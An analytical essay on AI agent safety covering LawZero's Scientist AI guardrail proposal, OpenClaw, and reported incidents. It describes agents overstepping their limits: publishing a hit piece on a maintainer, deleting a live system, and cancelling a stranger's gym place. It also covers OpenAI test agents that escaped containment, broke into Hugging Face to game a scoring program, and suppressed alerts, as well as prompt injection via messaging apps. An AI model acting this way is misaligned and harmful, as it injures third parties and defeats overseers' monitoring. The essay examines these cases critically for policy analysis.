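The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous to begin with, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

The algebra is simple, but the result is only as strong as the argument that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies to 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. To cause severe harm to all 100 users, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

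However, errors like these may well not be independent. A predictor that generally underestimates slow psychological harm could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. The safety case acknowledges that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the astronomical number no longer follows, and R could be far larger.

The argument for a small C is that training does not directly reward predictors for being dangerous, so dangerous ones could become more common only by accident. This is plausible, but the proof assumes a limit on such accidents rather than deriving one. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, which might show that R is too large, but failing to find any would not show that R is small.

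The safety case also requires that nobody rig the data or the starting assumptions, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The software that separates facts from claims so far exists only as a list of requirements. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on top of a predictor. It is a serious argument that one component would be unlikely to develop hidden goals, but it is far from a guarantee that a finished product is safe.

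### How the guardrail would refuse an action

When the predictor works as a guardrail, ordinary software sits between the agent and its tools. In the kitchen firm, a check would go roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes to pay £9,000 into the account named in the email.
2. The software asks the predictor how likely the payment is to cause a harm on a list that people have drawn up, such as sending money to a fraudster.
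3. It asks how likely the same harm is if the agent does nothing.
4. If the payment adds more risk than the limit allows, the software blocks it.

Safety rules are often ambiguous, so the 2025 design has the predictor check an action against several readings of a rule and treat it as risky if any sufficiently plausible reading forbids it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The software that checks the agent compares the predicted consequences with its limits. Besides blocking the action, it can let the agent proceed, request further checks or a person's approval, or switch to a safer fallback. This could make approval checkpoints much more practical, because the kitchen-fitter would see the few doubtful payments instead of all 200 of the agent's daily actions.

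The guardrail also applies to the predictor's own answers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

Refusing an action only helps if doing nothing is safe. Holding back an invoice for a day is usually harmless, but stopping halfway through a database transfer might not be, so an agent doing that job would need a safe way to stop.

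A capable agent might also find actions whose danger the predictor underestimates. An agent could do this without intending to cheat, by revising a blocked plan until some version got through. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. This is demanding, because a guardrail for the best agents would need one of the best predictors.

No check of this kind can be perfect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent either safe or unsafe will be wrong about at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. But a guardrail that errs towards refusal can still be useful, because most of its mistakes would be to block harmless actions, which wastes time but seldom hurts anyone.

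### Choosing the limit

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If every action carried a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, the company could expect one harm a day on average.

Most actions, such as reading a calendar, would carry a risk far below the limit. If the average risk were a hundredth of the limit, the company could expect one harm every 100 days. If 100 companies used agents in the same way, they could again expect about one harm a day between them. A limit that looks strict for a single action can therefore permit a lot of harm across an economy.

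This company would need to limit each action's probability of harm to about 1 in 3.65 million to guarantee no more than one expected harm a year, even if every action reached that limit. Confirming that the predictor was accurate at such low probabilities would be hard, because testers would need millions of comparable cases. A stricter limit would also block more useful work. If the guardrail stopped 1% of actions and a person spent thirty seconds reviewing each stopped action, the reviews would take fifty minutes a day.

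The safety case separates the limit for a single answer from the limit for a whole deployment, since many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. It measures both as a rise in the logarithm of the odds of harm, compared with giving no answer. The limits are therefore relative, and a rise of 0.1 increases the odds by about 10%, whatever they were before. That adds about one in ten million to a one-in-a-million chance of harm, but about one in a thousand to a one-in-a-hundred chance. The same limit could be very strict for an invoicing assistant and lax in an intensive care unit.

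Mathematics cannot determine what the limit should be. The risk of a misdirected payment and the risk of a death need different limits, and the company that profits from the agent's work is poorly placed to decide how much risk its customers and neighbours should bear. When asked who would define right and wrong for such a system, Bengio (2025) answered in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that it should be a social choice, "hopefully in a democracy". The safety case, however, leaves both limits and the definition of harm to the designers. Regulators would need to make at least some of these decisions, particularly where the harm would fall on third parties.

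### Whether a predictor would stay a predictor

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known objection to this kind of plan nearly a decade before Bengio's paper. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Branwen argues that "tool AIs", which provide information and leave people to act on it, will lose to agents in two ways.

One objection to building AI that only predicts is economic. A person has to read and approve each recommendation, which slows the system down, so a firm that lets its software act will outcompete a firm that doesn't. Another objection is that an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which lines of thought to pursue, and it learns more by choosing well. A system that only receives data would therefore fall behind even at prediction.

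Much of what has happened since supports Branwen. Companies have rushed to sell agents, and they use reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer. LawZero is trying to get some of the same benefits in another way. Its paper *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. The generator can suggest useful intermediate steps, such as the outline of a proof, without being rewarded for changing the world. This answers part of Branwen's argument about intelligence, but only experiments can show whether such a system would keep up with agents.

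It would also be easy to turn a predictor into an agent. A programmer could ask it what someone pursuing a given goal would do next, carry out the predicted action, feed back the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves. They want guardrails, tight security around the system, and laws to prevent its misuse.

When an audience member raised a similar point, Bengio replied that anyone who builds such a loop does it deliberately, whereas the real problem is agency that nobody controls. That is a good answer to the worry about accidents, but it does little about a thief who copies the predictor and leaves out the guardrail. Bengio acknowledged in the same reply that even a well-meaning developer who asks the predictor what an agent would do has to deal with self-preservation again.

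Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed an earlier way to get the benefits of very capable AI without a single powerful agent. It described "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task with limited time and resources. A business might use one service to read invoices, another to forecast its cash flow and another to draft letters. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving.

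Drexler's services could act within their tasks, while Scientist AI would be a single, very general predictor that takes no actions. Both plans rely on people to put the parts together and decide what they are for. Branwen's economic argument is a problem for both, since customers will pay someone to assemble the parts for them. So far, companies have mostly sold general models connected to many tools, which is nearly the opposite of what Drexler proposed.

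### The argument from competition

Mitchell's point that a responsible company can lose users to a faster rival is also an argument for building agents. If one developer stopped building them, the world might have just as many agents, and that developer would have less money and less influence over how people use them. Governments make a similar argument about rival countries. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. He suspects they believe this partly because they want to see their own work as beneficial.

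The argument is fairly strong against a company stopping alone. It is much weaker as a defence of building agents, because every company can make it about the others, even when all of them would be better off if everyone stopped. It supports a binding agreement at least as well as it supports a race. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope a safer way to get the benefits of AI would make an agreement easier, because countries would have less to give up.

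That hope is reasonable for scientific research, where the main product is knowledge, but less convincing for work that consists of carrying out tasks. The kitchen-fitter bought an assistant to pay invoices for her. If it could only estimate which ones were genuine, she would still have to pay them herself, however good the estimates were.

The guardrail largely avoids this difficulty, because a company could add one without giving up its agents. The only drawbacks would be computing costs, delays and some wrongly blocked actions, and customers might even prefer a guardrail that prevented expensive mistakes. A company would still be tempted to loosen the limit whenever a rival's agent got more done, which is another reason for somebody else to set it.

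### What LawZero has built so far

By late 2026 LawZero had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to show its first working products in 2027. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* says LawZero's immediate goal is to build a tool that attaches to existing commercial models.

LawZero has published experiments, but on other developers' models. In one study on its research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models could identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. This might matter for safety testing, because a model that detects such changes could perhaps also detect when it is being trained. The study does not test whether Scientist AI works.

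A particular concern is whether the methods for weighing theories will work at scale. When Bengio and colleagues published their plan in 2025, researchers had tried these methods only in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than those of frontier models. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in new funding from Canada and Germany, part of which will pay for its own computing infrastructure. But METR's estimates imply that agents' time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and a guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks. If LawZero is a year or two late, its predictor may be too weak for the agents that most need checking.

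The 2025 plan starts with a quicker version, which adapts an existing language model to estimate risks, and only later trains a predictor from scratch. The adapted model would have learned by imitating people, which is one of the sources of hidden goals that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. The safety case would therefore not apply to it, though it might still be a better guardrail than those in use today.

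### Bengio's position on agents

Bengio now accepts agents, provided developers build them on a predictor that people can trust. This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because his April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), already presented AI without agency as a possible path towards safe agents, though he focused mostly on the absence of agency. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he agreed that he could have explained the idea better, since agents are what "the world is demanding and building".

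In this version of the proposal, separate software that people can inspect would hold the goals and plans, and the predictor would check the software's proposed actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current research direction and confirms that the safety case does not cover them. LawZero would therefore need a further argument that an honest predictor remains safe once developers give it goals and tools.

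Bengio has moved from supporting only systems that do not act towards supporting agents when stated conditions are met. He says nobody has met those conditions yet, and CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reported in November 2026 that he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems in the meantime.

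## OpenClaw and other agents in ordinary use

Someone would need to enforce Bengio's conditions, but some agents already in use have no one who could do so. OpenClaw, for example, is an AI agent that anyone can download for free and run on a personal computer. Nobody approves its users or can recall the copies they have made. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it under another name in November 2025, and it spread quickly in early 2026.

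### What OpenClaw does and what it can reach

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw as software that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, a long-term memory, a set of tools and a scheduler. OpenClaw has no model of its own. The user gives it instructions through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, much as she might text an employee. The United Nations University (UNU) credits OpenClaw with making agents usable by people who cannot write code.

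OpenClaw can do roughly what its user can do on a computer. In *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints a list of what users typically give it access to: the computer's command line, a browser already logged in to their accounts, their files, their email and their calendar. By default, a timer starts the agent every 30 minutes to check for scheduled tasks, and it acts without asking. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) points out that a sentence typed into a chat can therefore lead to a command being run on the user's computer.

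Other people can reach the agent too. WhatsApp has no separate accounts for bots, so if a user links her own number, every message she receives becomes input for the agent. A stranger can then send text that the model mistakes for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If the kitchen-fitter linked OpenClaw to her phone and her bank, a thief might not need a convincing invoice. *Agents of Chaos* describes a study in which twenty people spent two weeks trying to break a handful of OpenClaw agents that people other than their owners could talk to.

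Some users have also left the web page that controls their agent open to the internet. According to Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, an outsider could then read every password and key the agent uses, write to the owner's contacts in her name, and copy her data in a way that looks like normal traffic (Krebs on Security, 2026). Version 2.0, released in August 2026, is easier to install but still does not turn on its sandbox by default.

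### How many people use such agents

By 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and developers had copied the project there 47,700 times. The number of people who run it is uncertain, because a star is more like a bookmark than an installation and free software has no sales figures. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that many users buy a small computer to run it and leave it on day and night.

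Commercial agents have reached far more people. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, for its more expensive plans in September, and on 2 December opened them to customers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request.

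Zuckerberg's figure counts accounts, not people who rely on an agent every day. Still, Muse and Dots make an assistant like the kitchen-fitter's available to almost anyone. They also differ from OpenClaw because Meta and OpenAI can suspend a customer or change the agent's permissions for everyone at once, which matters a great deal for regulation.

### What agents add to people's work

People adopt agents because they expect to get more done, and the best controlled evidence suggests that they often do. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit the text, and choose or generate images. In results updated in October 2026, people with agents made 50% more advertisements per worker. Their text was better, their images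 were worse, and their advertisements were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

The 50% figure is per worker, and a pair of people counts as two workers, so one person with an agent would still have made about a quarter fewer advertisements than a pair did. For an employer who pays each worker, that is still a large gain. The participants came from an online panel and were not professional marketers, so it is hard to say how much an advertising agency would gain.

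The agent in this experiment could do everything its human partner could do except submit the finished advertisement. Ju and Aral therefore measured the benefit of an agent with a final approval checkpoint, and their result provides little evidence about what a user gains by removing the checkpoint and leaving OpenClaw to run overnight.

Evidence on longer jobs comes from Perplexity, which sells both an AI search engine and an agent. Buteau summarises a June 2026 paper by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, who found 10,000 cases in which the same user had given nearly identical requests to both products. They estimate that a person would take 269 minutes to finish the work with the search engine and 36 minutes with the agent, including time to review its output. Even a much smaller saving would matter. But the 269 minutes is an estimate of work that nobody did, the users chose when to use the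 agent, and the data come from the company that sells it.

Results for programmers are mixed. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) collects several trials of AI tools, including three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. In a smaller trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI on their own projects. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The developers' predictions are more worrying, because they had expected AI to save them 20–24% of their time. If experts can get even the direction of the effect wrong, a user's belief that her agent saves her time is weak evidence that it does.

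A more recent test, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), also found no gain. Industrial developers worked with and without an agent on two separate days. Those with the agent did not complete more tasks, finish sooner or produce software that worked better. Their inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in the quality and readability of their code narrowed by the second day. The benefits seem to depend heavily on the job and on experience with agents, which is a reason to let people practise using them.

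There are arguments besides speed for leaving OpenClaw alone. It gives sole traders who can't afford a human assistant some of the same help, and some freelancers already use it to research possible clients. Users can choose the model, keep their files on their own computers and carry on if a company raises its prices or closes a product. Because the code is public, outsiders can study it and warn people about its faults, as O'Reilly did. A rule that allowed only agents run by large companies would be easier to enforce, but it would give those companies a good deal of power over how people work.

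### The attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, free software that many scientists use to draw charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account submitted a small speed improvement to the project, for a task the maintainers had marked as suitable for newcomers. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Shambaugh recognised the work of an AI agent and closed the submission. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

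The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent looked into Shambaugh's background before it wrote the post. 404 Media reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it. Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post was about 1,100 words long and appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked day and night. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post online.

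The agent's owner eventually came forward anonymously. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh reproduces the owner's explanation that the agent was "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix faults in scientific software. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the owner's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

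The owner also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the owner did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

The owner had taken one sensible precaution by running the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts. This protected the owner's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish anything about other people. If an agent's job involves writing to strangers, the safeguards also have to cover what it sends out.

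Nobody has verified the owner's story. Shambaugh's own estimates are a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He supports them with details such as the speed of the posts and the differences between the owner's spelling and the agent's. Gizmodo said that some people were too ready to believe the story, and 404 Media pointed out that people had often posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

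Shambaugh argues that whether the owner ordered the attack hardly matters to the next target, who faces harassment that is easy to carry out and untraceable either way. He is right about the target, but the distinction does matter for prevention. A penalty might deter an owner who orders an attack, but an owner who never reads the agent's posts has to be given a reason to read them.

### The Kiro outage

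Companies can fail to supervise agents on their own systems, even though they should be better placed to do so. In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem by itself, and part of Amazon's cloud computing business was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites a Financial Times investigation in which one insider called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report that the agent had the same permissions as a human operator and that no second person had to approve its changes.

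Amazon blames user error in configuring access controls and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also flatly denies the Financial Times' report of a second outage. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that an AI agent made it.

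The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Somebody gave the agent overly broad permissions, as Amazon says, and the agent then made a bad choice that nobody checked. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which both tightens permissions and brings back human judgement. "User error" is a fair description if it includes the decision to let the agent work alone.

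In a later incident, an AI tool only supplied information, as the system had in the false missile alarm of 1980. Amazon said in March 2026 that an engineer had followed the tool's inaccurate advice, drawn from an out-of-date internal page, before one of several disruptions to its shopping site. The company maintains that AI did not cause that disruption either.

### Whether the user's consent is enough

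The simplest argument against restricting OpenClaw is that adults may take risks with their own affairs. The user installs the agent, chooses which accounts to connect, and loses her own files if it goes wrong. This is a good argument for many uses, such as letting an agent reorganise holiday photographs on a spare computer.

But Shambaugh never agreed to anything, and an agent can harm other people even when it serves its owner well. In August 2026, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a full class at an Australian gym. The agent found that the booking site would let it cancel other people's places, and tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list. The cancellation went through, and the agent told its user that he had moved up from fourth to third. The argument from consent tends to assume that owners will restrain a badly behaved agent because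 they suffer from its mistakes, but here the owner gained from behaviour that harmed a stranger.

Consent also has to be informed, and users often don't know what they have delegated. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connected it to websites for agents. He later found that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening possible partners. Luo had agreed to the access and the general purpose, but not to the dating profile. One of OpenClaw's maintainers has warned that people who cannot use a command line cannot use the software safely, but OpenClaw has made agents available to those people for the first time.

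An experiment suggests that reviewing an agent's work is not enough to understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code and extended it without the agent.

The students with the agent did the first job faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions and only slightly better when they extended the game. The agent had shown them each change and let them reject it. Those who accepted changes automatically tended to understand less. The students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well.

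The experiment used one small task and GPT-4.1, now an old model, and Balepur and colleagues tested whether people understood code rather than permissions. It is still relevant to consent, because these students had studied programming and had the work in front of them. An OpenClaw user who reads a one-line summary on her phone has much less information. Her agreement may also become outdated if the agent can rewrite the instructions she agreed to, as with MJ Rathbun.

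Harm to third parties is a good reason to attach duties to the use of an agent such as OpenClaw, but a much weaker reason to ban it. People impose risks on others without their consent all the time, for instance by driving. But drivers have to pass a test, display a number plate and carry insurance, and there are no similar requirements for the owner of an agent.

### What anyone can govern when the software is free

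OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so a ban would not remove the copies that people already have. Governments can advise users, as Singapore has done for OpenClaw, but users can ignore the advice. A more promising approach is to act through the things an agent depends on that other people control, such as the model that directs it, the accounts it logs in to and the websites where it acts.

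The company that supplies the model can refuse to serve an agent that misbehaves, if it notices. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. As Shambaugh points out, people can also run open models on their own computers, where no company can intervene. Refusing service will probably stop some careless users but very few determined ones.

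Safer default settings are an easier remedy for carelessness. The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after the project, could have every new installation start in a sandbox and ask before it publishes or deletes anything or spends money. An expert could switch these protections off, but beginners usually leave settings as they find them. As with any approval checkpoint, the agent would do less by itself.

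Banks and email providers could help by offering a separate login for agents. The kitchen-fitter's bank might issue one that can prepare any payment but send no more than £200 a day. That limit would hold whatever software she used, even if someone had tricked it. But it would apply only if her agent used that login, because the bank would find it hard to tell an agent working through her own browser from her. The gym's website needed a more basic fix, since it never checked whether the person cancelling a booking had made it. Fixing such faults is ordinary security work, but agents make it more urgent, and businesses that never chose to use an agent have to pay for it.

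Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. His case suggests that traceability is the most important of these. MJ Rathbun's profile presented it as an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh knew what it was when he closed its request, but he did not know who owned it. He contrasts this with Ars Technica, a news site that covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the site withdrew the article.

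A platform could record who owns each agent and disclose the name only to a court, which would let honest owners stay anonymous in public. But platforms cannot reliably tell agents from people. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that people pretending to be agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. Agents can pretend to be people at least as easily, so a platform that enforced the rule strictly would have to check everyone's identity, including people with good reasons to hide it. A reasonable compromise would be to require a verified owner only for accounts that post automatically or in large volumes, and accept that some agents will avoid the requirement.

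Liability rules for an agent's acts make little difference if nobody can trace its owner. MJ Rathbun's owner came forward voluntarily and made what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology, but never gave a name, so Shambaugh had nobody to sue.

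## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues had written their case against fully autonomous agents. The break-in was far more serious than the attack on Shambaugh a few months earlier. Shambaugh never learned who owned the agent that attacked him, but OpenAI acknowledged that these agents were its own. It had not released the model that led the break-in and had no plans to. Unlike OpenClaw, the incident therefore raises the questions of whether rules about releasing AI systems are enough and when a developer may put outsiders at risk to find out what a system can do.

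### The test and the missed warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI (2026), they ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers it uses in its public products, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking. It also used versions of the models that were less inclined to refuse such work.

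OpenAI ran the test without classifiers because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. This makes sense, because a test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers, and someone who stole the model would not keep them on. But with the classifiers off, only the test environment and the people monitoring it protect outsiders, so both have to be better than usual.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

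| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the message board; they let the test continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
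| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

When the staff on call in June let the test continue, OpenAI had known for a month that agents were going online without permission. That should have ended the test, whoever was on duty. The staff may have had reasons to continue, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things, which makes an alert easy to dismiss, and stopping would have interrupted the work. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" it could have responded earlier to some of the signs. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways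 its own researchers considered important.

Accounts differ on who noticed the break-in. OpenAI's first announcement credits its own security team with discovering the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI's tool did raise an alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the activity, which it had announced three days earlier. The alert may have been about a different intrusion, since Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own internal systems that day.

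OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

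OpenAI's decisions made the attack more likely, though nobody has suggested that it told the agents to attack anyone. Forlini reports that the agents behaved worst when they had very large computing budgets and problems that might have no solution. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results in unintended ways.

OpenAI did not include the agents' instructions in its report, so outsiders cannot check how much the wording contributed. The company also limited the outside review to 7–13 July, which excluded the decisions in May and June. The review is valuable for understanding how the agents behaved, but the reviewers could not assess the people who let the test continue.

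The reported damage was modest. The agents downloaded four private collections of code from Hugging Face and obtained working passwords. The company said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. But the outcome depended on what the agents were looking for, and they might have attacked a hospital if they had thought the scoring program was on its computers.

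### Why a rule about release would not have covered it

OpenAI describes the research prototype as "never intended for public release" and shut it down after the incident. A law requiring outside tests, a licence or a safety report before release would therefore never have applied to it. Such a law might have covered the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that version, which has its classifiers on, did not take part in the break-in.

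When 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the incident, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said the company had "released" an experimental model. By OpenAI's account, the model had not been released. The mistake matters because it suggests that checks before release would have prevented the attack.

Extending the law to internal deployment would help, but it might still miss a case like this, because a developer could argue that it was only testing the prototype, not deploying it. Hugging Face was in danger as soon as a very capable agent had tools and a possible route to the internet, whatever OpenAI called the exercise. A duty to contain and monitor such agents should begin at that point.

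Internal work is also much harder for outsiders to check. When a public product misbehaves, customers complain and journalists can try it. Nobody outside the company sees an internal test unless it goes wrong on someone else's computers, and even then the victim may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, then waited five days for OpenAI to explain that the agent was OpenAI's.

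The companies' own monitoring may not make up for this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites METR's testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

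Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI companies to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models and follow them. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). The break-in did far less damage than that. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which disasters companies must plan for, but a poor way to decide which incidents they should report to regulators. Airlines report near misses because the same fault might kill people next time, and a loss of control that does little damage is useful evidence for the same reason.

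Regulating internal work would give inspectors access to secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and requiring approval for every experiment would slow down safety research along with other work. A narrower rule could require developers to report every loss of control within a few days, and to get outside approval only for tests in which they remove safeguards from their most capable agents. European regulators are considering investigations of their own, although the European Union's AI Act has a research exemption that may cover tests like this one.

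### California's lawsuit

Because no law specifically covered the test, officials and campaigners have turned to more general ones. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

The state relies partly on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models and that OpenAI let agents enter other people's systems without permission. The first claim is more conventional. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, a court can compare the promise with the records without deciding how AI companies should run tests.

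California also argues that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, which in state law is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. This claim suits the case well because it does not depend on whether OpenAI sold or released anything. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. That wording makes the comparison too easy, since hardly anyone would defend unsafe testing. A court would do better to ask how much it would have cost OpenAI to run the same test safely. It would also have to decide whether a risk of future break-ins is enough for a nuisance when most of the public has not yet been harmed.

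California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. It is also hard to judge how careful OpenAI was without knowing the number of tests, because 80 failures in a thousand tests would be far worse than 80 in ten million. California says it cannot judge the full extent of the problem because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

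The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, about the list price of the AI that 170 OpenAI researchers use in a day. A different way of counting violations could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

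OpenAI told the Associated Press that California seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading developers have found. It says it has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and co-operated with the state. Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models also broke into real systems. Their admissions are a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct, because the more often such break-ins happen, the harder it is for any company to claim it could not have foreseen them.

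OpenAI's complaint points to a problem with relying on lawsuits. California built its case partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, so a company that kept quiet would have been harder to sue. Unless the law requires every developer to report incidents, developers may respond to lawsuits by disclosing less.

### The lawsuits from campaigners and Florida

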